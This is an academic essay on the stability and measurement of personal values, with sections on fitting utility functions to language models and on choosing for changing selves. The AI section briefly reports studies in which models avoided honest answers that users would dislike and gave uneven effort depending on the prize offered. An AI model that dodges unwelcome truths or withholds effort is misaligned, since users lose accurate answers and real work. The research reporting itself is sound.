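Most people's values are fairly stable over a few years. Bardi and colleagues report that in earlier studies of people with no particular life changes, the correlation between two sets of value ratings was about 0.90 after a month and 0.60 after two years. If the first figure is below 1 only because of noise in the answers, the correlation between people's underlying values after two years is about 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. Adolescents seem to change somewhat more. *Stability and change of basic personal values* (2025) found three-year correlations ranging from 0.30 for self-direction in action to 0.56 for conformity to rules.

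These correlations measure whether people keep their places relative to one another. If everyone's rating of security rose by one point, the correlation would still be perfect, even though everyone had changed. A low correlation could mean that people changed for good or only for the week of the survey.

The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, separated lasting changes from temporary ones. They compared two models of how a person answers the same question at successive times. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one:

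yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ,

where vₜ stands for whatever has influenced the person since. In the settled dispositions model, each answer varies around a baseline U that doesn't move:

yₜ = U + vₜ.

An influence carries over into later answers under the first model but fades under the second. Three surveys of the same people are enough to distinguish the models, because if people update, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does.

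Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 items from the General Social Survey, in which the same American adults answered questions three times over about four years. One item was about whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all the changes were temporary, about half of these people, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the difference of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. If we assume that everyone who had truly changed kept the new answer and that half of the others repeated it by chance, the number rises only to 37, or 1.6%.

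Of the 183 items, 75 showed no evidence of lasting change. Among the rest, such evidence was somewhat more common for younger people, and for public behaviour such as churchgoing than for private attitudes. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) reanalysed the same items with a different statistical method, testing three groups of respondents separately. The settled model fitted better in 71% of 536 tests and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive.

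Four years is a short part of a life, though. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) used panels lasting up to 36 years and a model that gave each person their own gradual trend. This model fitted best for 297 of 428 items, but people moved on average by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Kiley, Vaisey and three colleagues have since argued that the dispute over whether adults change arose partly because it was posed as a yes-or-no question. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues examined 609 items from seven surveys in five countries and found that lasting change was common but usually small compared with existing differences between people.

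Most of this evidence concerns attitudes and habits, which could change more or less easily than basic values. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) tracked both values and attitudes and found that they were fairly stable and changed gradually. Values seemed to influence later attitudes, such as those towards marriage and income equality, more than attitudes influenced later values, but the effects were small. This modestly supports the view that values underlie more specific preferences.

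Bardi and colleagues surveyed each group only twice, so they couldn't separate lasting changes from temporary ones, as they acknowledge. The circular pattern of changes they found may partly reflect values fluctuating together around a settled level. A third survey would show whether the changes that fit this pattern last.

### Change through new generations

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. A society can change this much even if few adults change their minds, because younger people replace older ones.

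Suppose 60% of the older half of adults and 20% of the younger half support a law, so average support is 40%. Over thirty years, the older half dies and is replaced by a new generation, only 5% of whom support the law. Average support falls to 12.5%, although nobody has changed their mind.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart explained changes in basic values by generational replacement. He argued that people form their priorities mainly while growing up, and that those who grow up in peace and prosperity give more weight to self-expression and less to material security. As societies become richer, each generation enters adulthood with different priorities from the last. Kiley and Vaisey see their results as broadly supporting this type of explanation.

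According to Setionago (2026), in *How your personal values change as you age*, young people tend to care more about excitement, pleasure and achievement, and older people more about security and tradition. This difference alone can't show whether people's values change as they age, because the older people may have held theirs since their youth.

Studies that follow people of different ages can separate the two explanations, but they don't entirely agree. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed adults for 12 years and found that values differed between generations and also changed within individuals, mainly young adults. They found no change within individuals in the oldest generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu studied 10,860 Dutch adults aged 25 to 70 over 11 years. They found few differences between generations, but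 individuals' values continued to change into late adulthood.

Inglehart's account partly supports both sides of the larger dispute. Adults' priorities are mostly settled, as a defender of fixed preferences would expect. But those priorities differ between generations because they grew up in different conditions, which conflicts with Stigler and Becker's claim that everyone has similar tastes.

### Life events

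Adults' values may change more when their lives change more. Bardi and colleagues gave the Australian participants a list of 33 life events, each scored by how disruptive it usually is, from 20 points for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with more points over the two years tended to change their values more, with a correlation of 0.25. Age was more weakly correlated with value change, at −0.15.

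A correlation of 0.25 means that life events accounted for about 6% of the differences in how much people changed. The events didn't predict which way people would change. Tradition was the only value whose amount of change was related to life-event points, and it rose for some people and fell for others. Bardi and colleagues suggest that a shock may strengthen one person's faith and destroy another's. Adding up points for different events may also hide their separate effects, since a divorce and a promotion could push values in opposite directions.

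Some changes after major events are temporary. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and his colleagues found that the values of Ingrian Finnish migrants had rebounded two years after they moved. Other researchers found that people surveyed after the September 2001 attacks gave more importance to security than those surveyed earlier, but that its importance later returned to normal.

Events that people choose, such as parenthood and emigration, are harder to study because those who choose them may already have different values. If new parents care more about security than their childless friends do, they may already have done so before deciding to have children. Researchers therefore need to survey people before the decision and follow similar people who decide otherwise.

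### Could fixed tastes explain the same changes?

A defender of fixed tastes could accept most of these findings, because how important people say security is may depend on how much of it they have. Suppose a woman's utility from savings is 10√s, where s is the number of months she could live on them. When she has 16 months of savings, one more month adds about 1.25 to her utility. If she loses her job and her savings shrink to four months, one more month adds about 2.5. She might well say that security has become twice as important to her, although her utility function hasn't changed. Once she rebuilds her savings, her rating should fall again, much as ratings of security did some time after the September attacks.

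The defender can explain opposite movements too. If a new manager rewards obedience and punishes initiative, an employee has more to lose by acting independently. She may pursue conformity more and self-direction less, and rate the two values accordingly, for the same reason that people buy less of something when its price rises.

Explanations based on scarcity and prices predict that values will return to their old level when circumstances do. A study of emigrants who go home could test this by surveying them before they leave, while they are abroad, and several years after they return. If their priorities were still different once their income, savings and surroundings were much as before, scarcity and prices couldn't explain the difference. A defender of fixed preferences could still attribute it to a skill or habit built up abroad, like Stigler and Becker's music capital, but would need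 separate evidence of that skill or habit.

Another test could build on Maio's experiment, because a short laboratory session hardly affects anyone's income or skills. The session might give people new information, so a control group should receive the same facts without the exercise meant to raise a value. If only the group that did the exercise still made different choices months later, and cared less about the opposite value in raw as well as centred ratings, that would be strong evidence that values can change without new information and that they change together. Either study would need many participants. If only 2% of adults changed in a lasting way over four years, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them.

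## Whether values can be measured

Much of the evidence on value change comes from people rating their values on questionnaires. If a woman rates security 6 out of 7 and novelty 3, we can conclude that security matters more to her, but not that it matters twice as much, just as 6 °C isn't twice as warm as 3 °C.

### Ranks, distances and ratios

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much one can change their numbers without losing information.

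| Scale | Permitted changes | Everyday example | A claim about values that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Places in a race | Security matters more to her than novelty |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding any number | Temperature in Celsius | One raise matters as much to her as another |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length | Security matters twice as much to her as novelty |

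A claim about ratings makes sense only if renumbering the answers in a way the scale permits cannot turn it from true to false. An ordinal scale shows only the order of the answers, so any renumbering that keeps the order is permitted, and this can reverse a comparison of averages. If two sisters both rate security 4, and two brothers rate it 2 and 5, the sisters have the higher average, 4 against 3.5. But replacing 5 with 9 keeps the order and raises the brothers' average to 5.5. Researchers who average ratings, or centre them as in the studies of value change, therefore assume that the answers are evenly spaced.

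A person's choices among von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries produce an interval scale, but they may also reflect how she feels about risk. Another method doesn't use lotteries.

### Building a scale from trade-offs

In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory of additive conjoint measurement, which derives distances from trade-offs between two goods. Suppose a woman compares jobs by salary and free time. A researcher asks what salary with 20 free hours a week would be as good as €30,000 with 25, and she says €34,000. The researcher then asks what salary with 20 hours would match €34,000 with 25, and she says €39,000.

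Each raise is worth as much to her as going from 20 free hours to 25, so the raise from €30,000 to €34,000 is worth as much to her as the raise from €34,000 to €39,000. Her judgments that one job is as good as another are therefore enough for the researcher to place the three salaries at 0, 1 and 2 on an interval scale.

This works only if salary and free time are separable. If free hours are worth more to her when she can afford to travel, the five hours count for more at €34,000 than at €30,000, and the two raises aren't equal in value. The researcher can test for separability. Suppose she also finds €34,000 with 25 hours as good as €30,000 with 30 hours. Going from 25 to 30 hours is then worth one unit too, so €39,000 with 25 hours should be as good as €34,000 with 30. If she needs €42,000 instead, no sum of separate scores fits her preferences.

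The earlier example of honest and dishonest success would fail such a test, but lotteries could still provide an interval scale for whole outcomes. A ratio scale would also need a true zero, such as a level of security that is worth nothing to the person. Even then, "twice as much" would depend on whether we compared a week of each value or a lifetime.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

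Every method of this kind assumes that a person's answers don't depend on how the researcher asks. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this with pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values were $3.95 and $3.94.

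They asked 173 students to choose between the bets in six such pairs. The students later stated the lowest price they would accept for each bet if they owned it. Of the students, 127 (73%) set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer.

A common explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people choosing between bets focus more on the chance of winning. The two procedures rank the bets differently, so the problem arises even when measuring only the order of people's preferences.

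The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the students had no reason to think carefully, so they repeated the experiment with real money in 1979. When people played for money, 70% of the choices that favoured the safer bet conflicted with the stated prices, compared with 56% when they didn't.

Many psychologists have concluded that people construct preferences when asked for them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this research, including the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Uncertainty about what one wants may have a similar effect. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow.

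Plott later replied that people do have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. This has some support. When Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with people to profit from their reversals, the reversals became rare within a few rounds. But those people may have learned how to stop losing money rather than which bet they had preferred all along. In 2009, Jacinto Braga and his colleagues found that repeated auctions reduced the usual reversals but made the opposite kind more common, which is hard to explain if practice simply uncovers a preference. People also can't practise some choices, such as having a first child.

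### How asking can change the answer

Asking about a value can also change it. According to Kanwal and Tran, people who have just made a choice often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. The order of survey questions also affects the answers. Someone who has just answered three questions about burglary may rate security higher than she would have beforehand, perhaps because safety has become salient, in Dietrich and List's terms.

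The burglary effect probably fades, whereas a choice may have a lasting effect. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving a values questionnaire to a random half of a sample in January and to everyone in June. If the two halves differed in June, answering the first questionnaire must have changed either people's values or the way they answer. This matters for long-running surveys because asking the same people the same questions many times could make their answers more stable than other people's.

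### Questionnaires, real choices and texts

No single instrument does best on every count.

| Instrument | Reliability | Comparability across cultures | Prediction of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value questionnaires | High over a few weeks | Schwartz's circle recurs widely, but habits of answering differ | Often weak for single choices |
| Choices with real stakes | Sensitive to procedure, as the bets show | The same stake matters more to poorer people | Direct, but only for similar choices |
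| Values inferred from text | Depends on who or what reads the text | Depends on the reader's language and assumptions | Largely untested |

The correlation of about 0.90 between value ratings a month apart shows that questionnaires are reliable, but people could give the same inaccurate answer twice. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares answers to one of Schwartz's questionnaires with choices in scenarios and finds only a weak match for both humans and language models. The scenarios were hypothetical, so this isn't evidence about actual behavior. We should also expect a weak match if values are broad, since any one choice also depends on things like money, time and other people. A fairer test would combine many choices by the same person.

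Studying choices with real stakes avoids relying on what people say they value, but those choices also depend on the constraints people face. A man who takes a night job may value his evenings as much as anyone else but need the money more.

When values are measured from texts, the result depends partly on who or what reads them. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), researchers used language models to label the Schwartz values in 588 story morals written by people and 392 written by AI. Google's Gemini found the values at a substantially higher rate than the other models, whether people or AI had written the morals. A researcher who used Gemini for one country's stories and another model for a second country's could mistake this for a cultural difference. Some developers have a language model turn a person's description of what she wants into utility scores. This is risky because a model's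 preference judgments can be inconsistent with one another (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026).

### Fitting a utility function to an AI model

Researchers have begun to measure AI models in the same way. A language model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, and if each question starts a new conversation, earlier questions can't influence later ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

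They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². It predicts that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, the figure is about 69%.

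The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. They also calculated exchange rates and report that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

A good fit to pairwise choices doesn't by itself make the distances between utilities meaningful, and the paper acknowledges that a ranking determines only the order of the utilities. The paper also tests the distances using lotteries. If a model's utility for an even chance of $100 or nothing is halfway between its utilities for $100 and for nothing, the fitted distances are consistent with how it treats risk. The average error in this test was smaller for more capable models, which is some evidence for an interval scale, though the remaining error may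 not be small.

Language models also allow a precision that is impossible with people. Before choosing a one-word answer, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible word. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that the choice exactly follows a standard economic formula for noisy choice, so a researcher can treat the logits as utilities. But the formula holds for any question, even a meaningless one, because it describes how the model picks words. The logits are exact for one prompt but may change when irrelevant details of the prompt change. The paper therefore distinguishes whether a model's choices are coherent about economic content from whether irrelevant features affect them.

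### When the format supplies the preference

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries from the exchange-rate study. Its answers favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but on a five-point scale it chose "no preference" for every pair.

They also found that listing survey answers in the opposite order, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved five leading models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in human answers, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another experiment, models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Their preference between long-term and short-term orientation shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1 when they had to give a reason before the rating.

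Mazeika and colleagues had found in their own checks that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages and across changes in spelling, wording and labels. These results are compatible with Khan's because all of the checks kept the forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues could also detect indifference by averaging over both orders of the options. A model with no preference often answers "A" whichever option comes first, and averaging turns this into a 50–50 split. Averaging improved their fit, which supports interpreting such answers as indifference.

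A consistent lean under forced choice is therefore a real feature of the model's behaviour, but we don't know how much it matters. Someone may name the same charity every time a friend insists she choose between two, even if she thinks them equally deserving or can't compare them, like the lawyer and the clarinettist. A forced choice can't distinguish being unable to compare them from having a slight preference. The neutral answer isn't decisive either, since training may have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives count equally. Khan and colleagues showed that the ranking of countries depends on the format, but they averaged ratings and didn't recalculate the exchange rates, so they didn't test the ten-to-one figure directly.

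Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, extended this comparison to 24 models and 16 values. They ranked each model's values once from direct questions and once from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them. Part of this fall comes from the scoring, which discards neutral answers and ranks the values from the remaining choices. Still, the same models can look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the researcher allows.

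### Do more capable models have more coherent values?

Later studies disagree about whether coherence grows with capability, partly because they test different things. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. The models tended to avoid long, tedious tasks and questions whose honest answers the user would not like. This design comes closer to real stakes than asking about hypothetical choices, though nobody knows whether a tedious task is any burden to a model.

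Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. Versions of a free speech outcome, for instance, might range from a right to criticise the local council to full protection for political speech. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome as it improves. On average, models passed in only 59.5% of cases, though they ordered the versions correctly 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly.

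A single small dip counts as a failure, so the 59.5% makes the models look more erratic than they are. A version's position on its ladder still helped predict choices the researchers had held back. The models' preferences therefore seem to have a rough order but not a fine one, which is a serious problem for interpreting small differences in fitted utility.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that larger models did not consistently do better. The small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 passed in 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% of cases without step-by-step reasoning, and in 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6% with it. Three models from one family are weak evidence against a trend across many families, but the results show that a model can avoid cycles and still respond erratically to improvements.

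Some inconsistency in a model's choices may arise because they reflect several rankings rather than one. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models whom a runaway car should sacrifice. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single noisy ranking did.

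Their statistical test assumes that every item is equally noisy, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary. Unequal noise could explain some of the violations, but not a true cycle, because in a Thurstonian model the outcome with the higher average is always preferred more than half the time. It is also doubtful that the extra rankings are values. Chawla and colleagues needed nearly five rankings to describe how one model, OLMo 3 7B, compared the populations of American cities, but only about two and a half to describe its moral choices. City populations are facts, so the extra rankings there probably reflect confused knowledge or rules of thumb, and some of the extra moral rankings may too.

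*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate preferences from mistakes by estimating both together, using 15 kinds of economic choice task. This should help show which preferences stay the same when the task changes.

### Do the fitted utilities predict anything else?

If a utility function describes what a model values, it should also predict the model's answers to other kinds of questions. Mazeika and colleagues report that the largest models named their highest-utility option in answer to over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

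Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave each model writing tasks and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

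The models could have done better work, because their work won 76.8% of comparisons when they were simply urged to try hard. Consequences also had some effect, since their work got worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful. Perhaps the models treated the harmful prize as a request they should refuse and the other prizes as irrelevant to the task. Whatever the reason, a utility function that predicts a model's choices almost perfectly may not predict its effort at all.

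### Counting values in conversations

Another approach is to observe how models respond to ordinary users. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic started with 700,000 conversations that people had with the company's Claude models during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for some interpretation or judgement, and had Claude list the values expressed in each response. They defined a value as any normative consideration that seemed to guide a response.

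This produced 3,307 values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and accuracy in 5.3%. Many other values depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of disputed events. Nobody had forced the models to choose, and a questionnaire with ten fixed values would have missed values like these.

Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels they checked, which shows the labels were plausible. But a reviewer who accepts "transparency" for a response might have written "honesty" if she had chosen the label herself. Claude was also reading its own conversations and, as Huang and colleagues note, may be inclined to see helpfulness in them.

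The counts are on a ratio scale, since 20,000 mentions are twice as many as 10,000. But they measure how often a value appears, not how much weight it has. A value that rarely comes up may still override all the others when it does. Claude strongly resisted users' values in only 3.0% of conversations, often by appealing to the prevention of harm.

### Which claims need a stronger scale?

The evidence supports many claims about how one person or one model ranks values. If a nurse ranks benevolence above power under several wordings, whichever is listed first, and with a neutral answer available, we can reasonably say that benevolence matters more to her. If her ranking reverses when the procedure changes, we should report the reversal instead of averaging the results. We can then represent her with a set of utility functions, one for each procedure.

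Interval claims have support in narrower cases, such as salary and free time, where a researcher can test for separability. Nobody has shown that the points on a values questionnaire are equally spaced, so the evidence doesn't support saying that someone's attachment to tradition fell by as much as her attachment to novelty rose, or that she values one twice as much as the other. To say that Poles value security more than Australians do, we also need to know that a rating of 5 means the same in both countries. A similar problem arises when one person compares her present self with a future one.

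The claim that GPT-4o values ten American lives and one Japanese life equally is ordinal, since it means only that the model ranks neither above the other. Mazeika and colleagues got this exchange rate by fitting a logarithmic curve to forced choices, and the ranking of countries disappeared when Khan and colleagues offered a neutral answer. We can say that the model's forced choices imply this rate. But to say that GPT-4o cares ten times as much about a Japanese life as about an American one, we would need a ratio scale and evidence that the preference influences what the model does when nobody is asking it to choose.

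## How to choose when one's values will change

A woman deciding whether to have a child may care more about her friends and her work than about family life, but expect that as a mother she would put the child first. She needs a single utility function to calculate expected utilities, and she has at least two candidates. She should stay childless according to her present one, but have the child according to the one she would have as a mother.

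The problem would not arise if rational people never changed their values. The closest thing to an argument that they don't comes from research on why people abandon their own plans.

### Plans that people abandon

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether someone who makes the best possible spending plan today will still follow it later if nothing unexpected happens. In his model, a person multiplies each future pleasure by a weight that depends on how far away it is. Strotz showed that she can count on keeping to her plan only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion with each additional day of delay, so that a pleasure t days away has the weight kᵗ for some constant k.

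Suppose a man instead gives a pleasure d days away the weight 1/(1 + d). He can have a treat worth 6 on day 10 or one worth 10 on day 11. On day 0, the first is worth 6/11, or 0.55, to him and the second 10/12, or 0.83, so he plans to wait. On day 10, the first is worth 6 and the second 5, so he takes the smaller treat. With a constant k of 0.9, he would have preferred the larger treat on both days, and with a k of 0.5, the smaller one on both days, which is impatient but consistent.

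Shefrin (2025) notes that economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean apparent changes of mind like this one. But the man still enjoys each treat as much as he ever did, and only its distance from him has changed.

Strotz thought that people who foresee such reversals respond in one of two ways. Some bind themselves in advance, as he did by having his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he earned less interest that way. Others give up the plan they like best and choose the best one they will actually follow.

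Peter Hammond later used this kind of consistency to defend expected utility theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he showed that only someone who maximises expected utility and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability can always plan to follow whichever path looks best at the start. Anyone else will sometimes have to settle for a path she likes less, because she knows she would leave the better one halfway. The woman who expects motherhood to change her priorities may be in this position. But Hammond's test uses her ranking at the start to evaluate all her later choices, so any loss from a change of values is measured by her earlier values. Nothing in the test justifies giving those values priority.

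### One decision and four ways to make it

*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) uses a small example to compare the main ways of choosing when one foresees a change in one's values. At 1:00 a man decides whether to log on to social media. If he does, he decides at 1:05 whether to log off. At 1:00 he prefers five minutes online to none, and none to thirty. Once he has logged on, he will prefer thirty minutes to five, but by 1:31 he will have returned to his original ranking.

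| Way of choosing | What he does | Time online |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Logs on, meaning to stop after five minutes | Thirty minutes |
| Sophisticated | Predicts that he would stay on, so doesn't log on | None |
| Binding | First installs an app that will log him off | Five minutes, less the cost of the app |
| Resolute | Logs on, then logs off because that was his plan | Five minutes |

The naive chooser ends up with the outcome he least wanted at 1:00 and will regret at 1:31. The sophisticated chooser avoids this but misses the five minutes. Only the resolute chooser gets what he wanted for free, but he has to act at 1:05 against his preference at that time.

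Many decision theorists doubt that this makes sense. If he logs off because he cares about keeping to his plans, then he prefers logging off after all, and the example misdescribes him. If he doesn't care about that, it is hard to see why he would log off. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier answer that a rational person follows the way of deliberating that serves her best overall, even when it leads her to a particular act that doesn't.

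The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) tests Gauthier and McClennen's answer on a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You get the money hours before you are due to drink, so when the time comes you have nothing to gain by drinking. If you know you will do whatever serves you best at the time, you can't form the intention, and you don't get the million. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that you should form the plan and then drink, which many people find absurd.

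Michael Bratman's version is more moderate. He thinks a person should generally keep to a plan if she would later regret dropping it. This explains why the man should log off, since he will be sorry at 1:31 if he doesn't. It helps the woman much less, because she will probably be glad whether she has the child or stays childless. Pettigrew adds that strict resoluteness would bind people for life to whatever plan looked best when they first made one. A person who planned her whole life at eighteen could never rationally act on anything she came to care about later.

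### Paying for a change of mind

The dean in Gustafsson's example made money from an academic whose preferences ran in a circle. Someone with orderly preferences can lose money in a similar way if those preferences change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines a friend with spare tickets to two musicals. In the morning a theatregoer prefers *Hamilton* and pays a little to get that ticket instead of a free one for *In the Heights*. In the afternoon she prefers *In the Heights* and pays a little to swap, so she has paid twice for a ticket she could have had for free. If her preference kept alternating, the friend could charge her each time it changed.

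She can avoid this with foresight. If she knows in the morning that she will change her mind, she also knows that if she buys the *Hamilton* ticket, she will end up paying twice and seeing *In the Heights*, so she takes the free ticket. She can also avoid it by commitment, if she can get her friend to promise to refuse the swap.

Both remedies have drawbacks. The man who buys the app, for example, pays for something he could have had free by logging off. But some people whose tastes change need neither remedy. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which naive and sophisticated choosers make the same plan, and a single unchanging utility function represents it. Someone who meets these conditions never revises her plan, even though her tastes change. An observer who saw only her purchases could not tell her from one of Stigler and Becker's consumers.

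Pettigrew also denies that being open to exploitation makes a person irrational. No other preferences would have served the theatregoer better in every situation. If she had preferred *In the Heights* all day, the friend couldn't have profited from her. But if the friend had offered a single, final choice in the morning, she would have chosen *In the Heights*, which she actually liked less at that time. She also has little reason to expect anyone to make exactly these offers at exactly these times.

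This reply is convincing for most changes of value, which are slow and hard to predict. It is less convincing for a gambler who becomes willing to lose far more money whenever he sits down at a poker table. The casino makes him the relevant offers every night, so he has good reason to stay away or ask the staff to limit his bets.

### Parfit's nobleman

Some people bind their later selves to guard against a lasting change in their values rather than a passing temptation. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to,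 and tells her to regard the man who begs as someone else. In middle age he asks her to consent. She may well feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

The nobleman's document resembles the app, but the man who logged on at 1:00 would be glad at 1:31 that he had bound himself, while the middle-aged nobleman will never be glad. Strotz had raised the same question about people who set up an irrevocable trust and later try to revoke it. He doubted that the question had an answer, because he thought that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals".

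Most readers sympathise with the young nobleman, but perhaps only because they approve of his generosity. Suppose a selfish young man feared that he would become generous, and signed a document to keep the land from the peasants for ever. Few people would want his wife to hold him to it at fifty. If that is right, values have no special authority just because they came first. Earlier selves still have more power, because only they can bind the others. A rule that always let present values decide would leave that advantage unchecked.

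### Choosing without knowing the outcome or the judge

The nobleman knew what owning land would be like and could guess how he might change. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people facing some of the largest choices in life don't know what the outcome will be like or how it will change them. A person can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, as with tasting a new fruit. An experience can also change what a person cares about most. Paul thinks that having a first child often does both. If so, a woman deciding whether to have a child can't assign a utility to motherhood by imagining it, and she doesn't know what she will want once she is a mother.

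An obvious reply is to treat the missing utility as one more uncertainty. From talking to parents, she might think there is a 70% chance that motherhood would be worth 9 to her once she had experienced it, and a 30% chance that it would be worth 2, for an average of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9. Paul objects that deciding such a personal matter from other people's reports would be inauthentic. But patients rely on other people's reports when they choose between treatments, and nobody thinks less of their decisions.

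The reply does not address the second difficulty. The woman might learn from surveys of parents how satisfied she would be, but those parents are judging by values they acquired when they had children. She still has to decide how much weight to give now to the satisfaction of someone with those values.

Paul suggests that a woman considering motherhood ask herself whether she wants to find out what it is like and who she would become. This question describes the choice accurately, and for some people it may be enough. But it doesn't help someone who is curious about motherhood and also attached to her current life, because she would need to know how much her curiosity should weigh against what she would give up.

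### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew considers several ways to avoid choosing between a person's present and future values. One is to look, as Stigler and Becker did, for a constant taste beneath the change, but he doubts that anyone can name a taste that would lead a woman to avoid parenthood before she has a child and cherish it afterwards. Another is to ask which values she would prefer to have, but that preference may change too, since a devoted mother will usually be glad that she is devoted.

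His own solution treats a person as a group of successive selves, and the present self as the member whose turn it is to decide for all of them. She should use her present beliefs, but replace her present utility function with a weighted sum:

u(x) = α₁u₁(x) + α₂u₂(x) + … + αₙuₙ(x),

where each uᵢ(x) is the utility that one of her selves would give to outcome x if x came about, and the weights add up to 1.

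Suppose she has one present and one later self, with these utilities:

| Outcome | Present self | Later self in that outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Childlessness | 6 | 6 |
| Parenthood | 3 | 9 |

If α is the weight she gives her present self, childlessness is worth 6α + 6(1 − α) = 6, whatever α is. Parenthood is worth 3α + 9(1 − α) = 9 − 6α, which is more than 6 only when α is less than 1/2. At a weight of 3/4, parenthood is worth 4.5 and she stays childless, while at 1/4 it is worth 7.5 and she has the child, even though she would now rather not. In the Open for Debate blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew compares this to voting against one's own narrow interests for the sake of other people.

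The table leaves out what she would think as a mother about the childless life she didn't lead. Krister Bykvist had argued for a similar exclusion in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). He considered a man who would prefer being single if he married and being married if he stayed single, and concluded that how a person would have felt about a life he never led is irrelevant to what he should do. Under Pettigrew's rule, this man can compare how much he would value each life while living it, even though he would prefer the other life either way.

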